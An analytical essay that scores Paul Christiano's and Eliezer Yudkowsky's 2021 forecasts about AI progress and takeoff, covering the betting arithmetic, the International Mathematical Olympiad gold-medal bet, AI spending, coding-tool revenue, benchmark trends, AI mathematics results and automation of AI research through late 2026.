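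In the comments, Christiano worked out roughly what small disagreements could achieve. Suppose there are eight unlikely events, and he gives each a 4 percent chance while Yudkowsky gives each 12 percent. If none happens, the evidence favours Christiano by

(0.96 / 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2.0 to 1.

If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by

(0.12 / 0.04) × (0.88 / 0.96)⁷ ≈ 1.6 to 1.

Christiano wrote "~1.5", which is close enough. The table shows how likely each result would be if one man's probabilities were correct.

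| Events that happen | Chance on Christiano's figures | Chance on Yudkowsky's figures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 to 1 for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| Two | 4% | 19% | 5.3 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| Three or more | 0.3% | 6% | at least 17 to 1 for Yudkowsky |

Eight bets like this could easily favour the person whose probabilities were wrong. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were correct, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none of the eight events happened and Christiano came out ahead. If Christiano's were correct, there would be more than a one-in-four chance that the result favoured Yudkowsky.

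If an observer started out undecided and wanted odds of 20 to 1 before deciding who was right, Christiano would need 35 of these bets to reach those odds, provided none of the events happened. Even by his own probabilities, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one of the 35 would happen. Allowing for the usual number of bets lost, he would need about 75 if his probabilities were correct, and Yudkowsky would need about 55 if his were.

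This assumes the events are independent. In AI they often aren't, because a single new method can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks at once. Dozens of bets on those benchmarks would then provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

They would need fewer bets on questions where they disagreed more. In another of Christiano's examples, Yudkowsky gives something crazy a 20 percent chance and Christiano gives it 5 percent. If five such events all fail to happen, the evidence favours Christiano by 2.4 to 1. Yudkowsky's estimate for a $10 trillion project was worth 20 to 1 on its own, as much as those 35 small bets in a row. They could have collected only weak evidence early on, and would have had to wait for strong evidence.

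Even 75 bets on trends would have shown only how often AI departs from its trends in ordinary years. That evidence would be relevant, because Christiano's confidence about takeoff rests partly on how rarely important technologies jump. But Yudkowsky could lose nearly all of those bets and still be right about the last year.

### Who should have gone first?

Christiano said he offered to bet on anything largely because he was frustrated. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprised people like Christiano, and Christiano thought this was nonsense. He argued that if their methods agreed about every question before the end of days, neither could have a better track record.

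When two people give an event the same probability, the result can't favour either of them. In November, Christiano said that Yudkowsky also couldn't win much by citing isolated surprises to which Christiano would have given a 10 percent chance. Yudkowsky would have to show that he had given them a higher chance, without losing too much on the boring outcomes that happen the other 90 percent of the time. If Yudkowsky had said 30 percent, each surprise would favour him by 3 to 1, but each time nothing happened the evidence would favour Christiano by about 1.3 to 1, so four or five uneventful cases would cancel out one surprise.

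Yudkowsky thought that Christiano should make narrower forecasts because Christiano was the one who saw the world as orderly. He asked Christiano to write up his view of the next five years. He said it would be better if they disagreed about it, but Christiano would still get credit for being right if they agreed. Yudkowsky also said that not being surprised by GPT-3 in retrospect was worth much less than having predicted it. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, for doing so.

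Yudkowsky was right that you don't need an opponent to earn credit as a forecaster. You can publish a narrow range and be right more often than the market or the public. But as Christiano pointed out, this doesn't show which of the two forecasts better. He asked what anybody would learn if he listed twenty unlikely events and two of them happened. If he had given each a 5 percent chance, the answer depends on the probability Yudkowsky would have given, which only Yudkowsky could supply. The result favours Christiano by 1.4 to 1 if Yudkowsky would have said 20 percent for each event, and Yudkowsky by 1.5 to 1 if he would have said 10 percent.

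Claiming to be more uncertain doesn't help either. Christiano said that someone who thinks anything could happen with Codex should be surprised each time the boring thing happens. Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky presented himself as the more open-minded of the two, although he was more confident that powerful AGI would come soon.

Christiano seems to have the stronger case on past record. He had also partly met Yudkowsky's request by giving forecasts for Nvidia, Codex and translation without waiting for Yudkowsky to take the other side. Yudkowsky softened his claim on 22 September. He said he was trying to replace it with the statement that when he used Christiano's style of thinking himself, it fit the past badly, and he didn't understand why it implied one thing and not another. He didn't need a better track record to criticize Christiano's argument in this way.

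Christiano also backed down a little. In the November comments, he said he didn't know whether betting was a good use of their time, and that if it was better to agree to disagree, it had been particularly bad of him to try to claim the epistemic high ground.

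## How did the Mathematical Olympiad forecast turn out?

Yudkowsky's forecast turned out slightly better than Christiano's. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Yudkowsky had given this at least a 16 percent chance, and Christiano had given it 8 percent. Contestants get three problems and 4.5 hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly the top 8 percent of contestants win gold.

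### From 1 percent to 8 percent

The forecasts began as a side remark in the comments under Yudkowsky and Christiano's first log. Christiano said theorem proving might become an important bellwether, because it could show what large models can do without spending billions of dollars on training infrastructure. Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic than Christiano about theorem proving, at least as a source of impressive demonstrations that made no money. He asked what Christiano thought AI *shouldn't* be able to do within five years.

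Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold, and said a win was significantly more than five years away. His median guess was that in five years automated solvers could do 10 percent of the problems on the IMO's shortlist, excluding geometry and one kind of inequality. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving lacked a key idea, as Go had before AlphaGo. He said he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano first put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1 percent, then revised it to 2 percent, and gave less than 4 percent for a gold by the end of 2025.

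Yudkowsky put less work into his forecast. A reader mentioned that Metaculus gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would meet the challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled the 8 and said "at least 16%". He then noticed that the challenge required the AI's makers to release it as open source before the contest, and left that condition out of his forecast. Christiano didn't care about the condition either.

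Christiano had been relying on his memory of the IMO from 2008, so he looked up some recent papers and found he had underestimated how often a contestant can win gold by solving only four of the six problems. Of the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, he thought a very impressive theorem prover could plausibly have won gold in two, would have found it tough but possible in four, and would probably have failed in the other four. He raised his forecast for gold to 8 percent. He separately put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on one of the papers at 4 percent.

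### The terms

Christiano set out both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), which he posted in February 2022 after OpenAI announced progress on formal mathematics. The AI had to exist before the contest and win gold under the contest's time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Silver and bronze wouldn't count. He thought silver or bronze was much more likely, at maybe 20 percent, though he had hardly considered the number.

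Christiano wanted to identify the hardest problem by a rule that nobody could adjust afterwards. The hardest problem would normally be problem 6, the last on the second day. If problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging things), it would instead be problem 3, the last on the first day. Christiano expected machines to find hard combinatorics especially difficult.

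The stake was epistemic credit, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit, meaning he had given that result twice the probability that Christiano had. Christiano said a gold might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He said he would raise them by less if an AI won gold in only some of the years, without solving the hardest problems.

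Some readers thought the two forecasts were badly matched. One, who had won an IMO silver and served on the jury of a harder contest, argued that winning gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem. He said a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6, a combinatorics problem. Another thought a machine was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because the people who choose the problems don't particularly care whether they are hard for machines. The outcome gave some support to both arguments.

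### Silver, then gold

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two systems together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28, one point below the gold threshold of 29. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

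OpenAI announced its gold-medal score on 19 July 2025. Its researcher Alexander Wei said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points. The model worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score.

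Google DeepMind reported the same score on the same five problems two days later. Its system, a version of Gemini, also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. IMO coordinators graded its answers by the criteria they use for students. The threshold for gold that year was 35, and 26 of the 630 students scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

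### Did it meet the terms?

Earlier in 2025, Christiano had explained how he would judge the result, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on forecasts. He would give no partial credit, so an AI had to solve enough problems completely. Proofs could be in formal or ordinary language. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he did not want to quibble over 6 points versus 7.

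| Term | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold | No: 28 points, gold at 29 | Yes: 35 points, gold at 35 | Yes: 35 points, gold at 35 |
| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | No: up to three days on some | Yes | Yes |
| System fixed before the contest | Unclear: AlphaProof kept training on variations of the problems | Apparently | Apparently |
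| Hardest problem, by Christiano's rule | Problem 3, unsolved | Problem 6, unsolved | Problem 6, unsolved |

The evidence is weakest on whether the companies finalized their systems before the contest. Christiano didn't want a company to see the problems and then adjust its system, or to make a hundred full attempts and report the best. But he had said he would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week and nothing suggested foul play. OpenAI announced its result three days after the second exam, and Google DeepMind announced its result five days after. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct, but it did not review the system that produced them, so there is only the companies' word on whether these conditions were met.

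The mathematician Terence Tao warned that conditions like these matter a lot. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes his comparison with a human team whose leader gives the students several days for each problem, lets them work together, or submits only their best answers. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could then reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed beforehand. His objection is a good reason not to rank the two companies by these scores, but it matters less for the forecast, because Christiano's terms allowed an AI to try many approaches at once, as long as the system chose among them automatically.

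In 2024, AlphaProof solved problem 6, which Google DeepMind called the hardest in the competition and which only five students solved. But Christiano's rule made problem 3 the hardest that year, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as Epoch AI (2025) noted in a preview of the next year's contest. Christiano had said he would rather choose the hardest problem after seeing the problems. Even if he had chosen problem 6, the extra days AlphaProof took would probably have disqualified its solution. In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, which neither company's system solved.

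Christiano's 4 percent forecast therefore held up. He can't claim much credit for it, though, because Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem. Even if Yudkowsky had said 12 percent, the failure to solve it would have favoured Christiano only slightly.

The gold would not have counted under the original challenge, which required an open-source AI. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), a companion market with a looser condition, resolved NO on 29 July. But Yudkowsky and Christiano had both dropped the open-source requirement in 2021.

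The main market stood at 45 percent shortly before the result and jumped to 93 percent after OpenAI's announcement. It would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a reader's comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, it resolved YES with Christiano's confirmation. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have given a formal verdict.

### What is one bit worth?

The evidence from the gold medal is the ratio of the two forecasts:

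0.16 / 0.08 = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10, or about an eighth of a bit.

On this evidence alone, and taking the numbers at face value, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and someone who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favour him by 2 to 1.

Christiano reduced his loss by one bit when he spent an afternoon with the old papers and raised his forecast for a gold from 4 percent to 8. At 4 percent, the ratio would have been 4 to 1. He pointed out that he had made this revision within a week and without seeing any progress in AI, so the size of his loss depends partly on how well he remembered a school competition. He also thought he would have said 10 percent if the terms had let companies attempt the 2025 paper until the end of that year. That forecast would have reduced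 Yudkowsky's credit to about 0.7 bits.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's but not especially good. He gave about a 16 percent chance to something that happened, and Christiano gave it 8 percent. One reader had posted 30 percent under the February post, nearly double Yudkowsky's number. Another reader thought most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16 percent. This bothered Christiano, who would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion.

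Christiano first wrote that a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A commenter thought this far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested raising the weight by 5 percent instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He said the forecasts compared what two people came up with after a few hours' thought, while everyone wanted to know whose *model* was right.

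### Does it say anything about takeoff?

Christiano had given reasons for thinking the result would be weak evidence. In the original thread, he said a gold medal could come well before AI had any massive economic impact. In the February post, he added that people had invested little in theorem proving, so it was no test of whether crowded fields progress smoothly. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate. He described the forecast as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

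This is in some tension with Christiano's promise in the same post to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent if there was an early gold. If his chance of a gold was 8 percent overall, those figures imply about 13 percent if takeoff would be hard and about 6 percent if it wouldn't. The gold would then favour a hard takeoff by 2.3 to 1, slightly more than it favours Yudkowsky as a forecaster. Christiano reasoned that an early gold would suggest that progress depends on where people direct their engineering effort rather than on slow, smooth scaling.

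The way the gold came about only partly supports this. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said the company had done very little IMO-specific work and had just kept training general models, which sounds a lot like the slow march. But he also said it had needed a research breakthrough, and his colleague Noam Brown said few people had believed in the idea behind it. Google DeepMind gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on IMO problems. In any case, theorem proving was no longer neglected by 2025, as it had been in 2021, because companies with enormous budgets were training their main models to reason.

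The result also had clear precursors. A specialised system had reached silver a year earlier, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already do. Evan Chen, the US team's coach, rated those five between 5 and 25 and problem 6 at 50, on a difficulty scale where 50 is "brutal". Google had announced in May 2025 that Gemini Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, solved the 25-rated problem in one of the tests after the contest. Epoch AI concluded that the new systems' main advance was reliability, since they got five proofs right with a single submission for each.

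Epoch AI considered the 2025 paper unusually lopsided. Only once before since 2000 had at least five of the problems been rated 25 or below. The gold threshold depends on how well the students do, so an easier paper raises it and doesn't necessarily make gold easier to win. A score of 28, which missed gold in 2024, would have been enough in three of the ten years before the 2025 contest. The colour of the medal is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI was improving.

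METR's time horizon was a smoother measure. On the trend METR published that March, it would have reached roughly 80 minutes by July, and IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. The match is partly luck, because METR's tasks were mostly software, but the gold would not have startled a forecaster using that trend.

Forecasters who tried to predict the first gold medal were still surprised. In July 2021, the median public forecast for it was 2043. The forecast moved to 2029 a year later and to 2026 by July 2024. Wei had forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on the much easier MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Yudkowsky had imagined shocking headlines one year and a gold medal the next, which happened a year late. This is decent evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future of AI is hard to predict, and Christiano had said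 in advance that he would count it that way.

In the 2021 thread, Christiano also said that the forecast was "stress-testing different parts of my model", and I think the gold medal counts most against him on this point. He had no good trend to extend, so he was relying on his general sense of what would be surprising. He described this as the other side of his feeling that AlphaGo and GPT-3 *weren't* that surprising. He had repeatedly used that feeling to argue against Yudkowsky. This was one of the few cases where he put a number on it beforehand, and it made him too confident.

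Writing before the gold, Christiano explained that he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own area, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they disagreed most. He also said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That is a large miss but not an absurd one, and he was fairly accurate about which problems would be hard. AI systems failed to solve hard combinatorics problems in both 2024 and 2025, though AI mathematics has gone far beyond the Olympiad since then.

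## How do their other forecasts look at the end of 2026?

Christiano has done better on how much people would spend on AI and on whether AI would gradually take over AI research, while Yudkowsky has done better on how suddenly some abilities would improve. World output has followed its earlier trend, which doesn't yet count against either.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about only some of these subjects in 2021. On the others, one of them gave no forecast or both said much the same, so anyone who scores them now is doing it in hindsight.

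| Subject | Christiano in 2021 | Yudkowsky in 2021 | Did they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on one AI project | $100 billion for a single model is only slightly high | More than the cost of one chip factory would start to surprise him | Yes, without dates |
| Income from Codex | Under $10 million a year, then doubling yearly | Stagnation or a leap, neither very surprising | Partly |
| Nvidia's markup | It will erode | No forecast | No |
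| Scores on MATH | No number | No number | No |
| Climb from human level to far beyond it | Years, not decades | Shorter each time | Hardly |
| AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis | One chance in three before sustained growth of 7 percent | 40 to 65 percent before the end of the world | Yes, with numbers |
| World output growing 10 percent in a year | Very likely before doom | Hard to achieve | Yes, without dates |
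| AI doing AI research | Gradually, before the end | Complete only after the end | Yes |
| One idea worth four times the computing power | Very surprising within a few years | He expects more of them | Yes |
| Getting past GPT-3's limits | More layers, perhaps a new training objective | At least one big change of architecture | Yes |
| Strict Turing test | Not before a four-year doubling | Not before the end | No |

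### Spending

A leading-edge chip factory costs about $20 billion, and AI companies have committed to spending far more than that. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 18 times the $50 billion at which Yudkowsky said an observer should start leaning towards Christiano, and 9 percent of the $10 trillion that he thought would favour Christiano by about 20 to 1. If the strength of the evidence grows by the same amount with each tenfold increase in spending, starting from zero at $50 billion, then $895 billion favours Christiano by about 5 to 1.

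That is probably too generous. The commitments run for years and pay for many models, as well as for serving customers. The day after he named these thresholds, Yudkowsky restated them as money put into a single *model*, and nobody has clearly spent $50 billion on one. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Christiano's $10 trillion isn't quite an independent forecast either. He gave it as his estimate for the whole effort, including chips and data centres, after reading Yudkowsky's guess at what Christiano would say.

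The industry's total spending fits Christiano's view better. In February 2026, Bloomberg put the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned for the year at about $650 billion, about 60 percent more than in 2025. That growth is very steep but well short of the tenfold jump in one year that Christiano said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky had said that AI investment in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has moved a long way towards that level, though it hasn't clearly reached it in a single year.

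Yudkowsky also said that he would concede a great deal if ordinary, fairly good programmers came to earn $20 million a year. In 2025 Meta offered one AI researcher about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. Very few people received offers like that, and ordinary programmers still earn far less than $20 million a year.

### Coding tools

Christiano's figure for Codex was too low almost from the start. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant built on Codex, went on general sale in June 2022 at $10 a month. Microsoft said Copilot had 400,000 subscribers after a month, which would bring in up to $48 million a year. OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models in March 2023 and later reused the name for a coding agent, so the forecast only makes sense as one about coding tools in general.

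On Christiano's curve, income that started at $10 million a year in mid-2022 and doubled annually would have reached about $130 million by February 2026. That month, Anthropic reported in *Anthropic raises $30 billion in Series G funding at $380 billion post-money valuation* that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning income at an annual rate of over $2.5 billion. Claude Code had been on sale for less than a year, and it was earning nearly twenty times what the curve gives for a whole line of technology.

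Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, like Codex. He deserves some credit, though he never made the bet. But the size of the miss also supports Christiano's wider picture, in which the AI industry rises to absurd levels quite fast. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times its revenue a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, so a little research did not suddenly produce enormous profits.

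Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. He said that if the world lasted until 2035, he could perhaps see deep learning becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. About a billion people used the internet in 2005, and more than a billion were using AI by 2026.

### Nvidia

Christiano was wrong about Nvidia's markup and its shares, at least so far. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was about 65 percent in the financial year that ended in January 2022. Four years later it was about 71 percent for the year and 75 percent in the final quarter. At a margin of 65 percent, Nvidia sells its products for 2.9 times what they cost to make, and at 75 percent, for four times. Over those four years, annual revenue rose from $27 billion to $216 billion.

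Christiano was willing to compare Nvidia with the chipmaker TSMC. From his forecast in September 2021 to the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times.

The competition Christiano expected did arrive. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips. But demand grew so fast that Nvidia could keep its prices up anyway. Christiano had put Nvidia's markup at tenfold, which Yudkowsky said sounded like a rather un-Christiano state of affairs. The markup's survival is mild evidence that a leader can stay ahead even when the rewards for catching up are huge.

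### From school mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis

When Cotra proposed betting on the MATH benchmark, the best score was about 7 percent. Jacob Steinhardt, whose lab had helped create the benchmark, had just paid professional forecasters to predict future scores. They expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3 percent, nearly the score the forecasters had expected for June 2025. Steinhardt made this comparison in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (July 2022).

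Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had recorded a number, but they had discussed what a break in the trend would mean. Cotra thought strong upward breaks on benchmarks should count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, whether or not he bet on a particular one. Christiano agreed that a big break in how performance rises with model size would be significant evidence.

By that standard, the trend on MATH broke sharply. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) had estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40 percent if the existing trend continued. Minerva had 540 billion (5.4 × 10¹¹). Its developers had trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, and they had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer. With a single attempt per question, it scored about 34 percent.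 Christiano's method allowed for late rises on hard problems, so he wouldn't have forecast anything as extreme as 10³⁵ parameters. Still, it looks like Yudkowsky would have won this bet if he had taken it.

MATH also gives a rough measure of how fast AI passed through the human range. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested a few people on the problems. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90 percent. Minerva passed the student's score in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist's in September 2024 with about 95 percent. Crossing that range took a little over two years, compared with about four in Go and decades in chess.

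AI systems narrowly missed a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and won one a year later. They moved on to research mathematics in January 2026, when they began to settle minor open problems posed by Paul Erdős with little human help. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, as Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, sixteen months after the Olympiad gold.

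Yudkowsky's prediction that these climbs would get shorter therefore looks right. It does little to distinguish his view from Christiano's, because Christiano had correctly predicted that the climb would take years rather than decades on all such tasks. Christiano had also expected AI to move slowly through the human range. Two years is slow compared with the hours or weeks of a foom, but fast for a field in which people spend decades becoming experts.

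The Riemann hypothesis is the better test, because both men gave numbers. The proof came before any sustained growth of 7 percent a year, an order of events to which Christiano had given one chance in three. Yudkowsky thought such growth very unlikely before the end of the world, so his 40 to 65 percent for a proof by then can stand in for the chance of a proof coming first:

0.40 / 0.33 ≈ 1.2, and 0.65 / 0.33 ≈ 2.0.

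The proof favours Yudkowsky by between 1.2 and 2 to 1, at most about as much as the Olympiad gold. He had hoped for more, saying at the time that he had a substantial chance of winning this one and being able to say "SEE!" with a year or two still left. But Christiano had discounted an early proof in advance, and Yudkowsky himself had worried that the problem might suit machine-learning techniques that were still far from AGI.

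### World output

World output hasn't grown by 10 percent in any year since the exchanges. The International Monetary Fund estimated growth of 3.3 percent for 2025 and, in January 2026, forecast the same for 2026. In the four years from 2022 to 2025, output grew by about 14 percent in total, far short of doubling. Growth was above 6 percent in 2021, but that was the pandemic rebound, which Yudkowsky had wanted to exclude.

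None of this settles the disagreement, because Christiano never said when the boom would start. He did guess that by the time AI took over improving AI, making and researching hardware and software would account for 10 to 20 percent of world output. The $650 billion that the four big companies planned to spend in 2026 is about 0.6 percent of world output. The whole computing industry is several times larger than that, but it would still have to grow a lot to reach the share Christiano guessed.

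The combination of famous proofs and ordinary economic growth is more awkward for Christiano, because he had said that very clever AI that added little value would be a sign that Yudkowsky was right. AI now looks extremely clever, and this barely shows in the growth figures, as Yudkowsky expected. But customers are paying tens of billions of dollars a year for AI, so it is hard to say that it adds little value. Christiano had also said that making such a mismatch measurable would take a lot of work, and nobody did that work in advance.

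### Who does the AI research?

When Christiano talked about AI doing all the research on AI, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen". Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if a powerful prototype appeared before AI had automated large parts of AI research, either because earlier versions weren't good enough or because big companies hadn't adopted them. Christiano expected AI to automate the research gradually, before such a prototype appeared. He repeated this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), where he wrote that AI improving itself would most likely look like AI doing research the way people do.

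The laboratories' own reports support Christiano. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (December 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work and thought it made them 50 percent more productive, but most said they could fully delegate only 0 to 20 percent of their work. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of the research.

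This doesn't mean that AI had reached Christiano's crossover point, at which the entire field moves twice as fast. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated their productivity had risen about fourfold. The company estimated that this sped up progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when staff become more productive.

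Self-reports like these may also be too high. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people are probably no better at judging their own speed.

AI now does a large part of the work of AI research, and the world has not ended. Christiano and Yudkowsky had different expectations about this, and it is one of the clearest results in Christiano's favour.

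### Was a new architecture needed?

Christiano felt GPT-3 wasn't missing any "core of generality". He expected the impression that it didn't really know what was going on to fade as models grew, and thought more layers would be enough, perhaps with a different training objective. Yudkowsky expected it to fade too, but only after a big architectural innovation. He thought AGI would need at least one more big idea, and maybe two to four.

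On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had got further than he had expected stacking more layers to go. He added that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it built the model, so it might have done more than add layers. Still, he acknowledged his error and was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 wouldn't end the world.

The largest change since then has been in training. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem in writing before answering, using reinforcement learning, which makes the steps that lead to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. Using only reinforcement learning, it raised an already trained language model's score on an American mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent without changing the model's architecture.

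Both men can claim reasoning models as support for their views. Christiano had allowed for a new training objective because he thought predicting the next word was too noisy a signal. But in the same conversation, he had asked Yudkowsky to classify possible innovations as small or large. One was to let a network take random internal actions and train these by reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he was picturing it correctly, but said it sounded large. A reasoning model does something close to this, except that its intermediate actions are written words.

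Other items on the list are just as hard to score. Yudkowsky said that a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) a hundred times longer would be a game-changer. GPT-3's window held about 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, and by 2024 Google had a model that could take in a million. Most leading open models now also use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token, a change Yudkowsky was tempted to call small. The networks companies have published are still transformers, so Christiano was right if "architecture" means the network and only partly right if it includes training methods.

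Christiano did worse on the size of individual advances. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (August 2025) estimated that reasoning improved results on mathematics and science tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would. Christiano had said that a fourfold gain would be very surprising, so this favors Yudkowsky. But Christiano was talking about ideas that take little work compared with what the field has already put in, and o1 came from one of the largest laboratories. OpenAI's lead was also short, since DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months.

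### Turing tests

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (March 2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat with a human and an AI at the same time and decide which was which. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the judges were students and paid volunteers.

Christiano's strict test was much harder. It required a skilled, practised judge and a human who was also trying to win. Nobody seems to have published a result from a test under these conditions. If an AI passed tomorrow, that would count against both men's forecasts.

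They also considered an easier test, in which somebody talks to the AI for an hour just to see whether it is as smart as a person. Yudkowsky thought GPT-6 or something like it might pass, but more by fooling people than by being smart. After the proofs of 2026, he looks wrong to have expected fooling people to matter more than intelligence.

### The forecasts for 2024

On 4 November 2021 Christiano answered several questions about 2024. He gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having fully self-driving cars by then, in which case he thought the company would probably be worth more than $3 trillion. If Tesla failed, he gave its rival Waymo a 10 percent chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. The outcome he considered more likely happened in both cases. At the end of 2024 Tesla's cars still needed a driver's supervision, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, and Waymo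 was open to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

His forecast for machine translation was more mixed. He expected translation about as good as that of an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could, at around a cent a word, with Google well ahead. He was about right on quality but far too high on price, since OpenAI's GPT-4o could translate a word for several hundred times less. Google didn't have the lead, either. In Kocmi and colleagues' (2024) comparison of systems for an annual translation conference, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose chatbot, was among the best in nine of eleven language pairs. Christiano also predicted that ordinary video calls wouldn't include good live translation, because "the world sucks". Google added spoken translation to its video calls in May 2025.

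Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3 already understood language well enough to translate very well, but that nobody knew how to make it do so. The success of general chatbots fits that suspicion well, but it also fits Christiano's method for building a good translator, which began with training a big language model. Yudkowsky asked most of the questions that day and gave almost no probabilities of his own.
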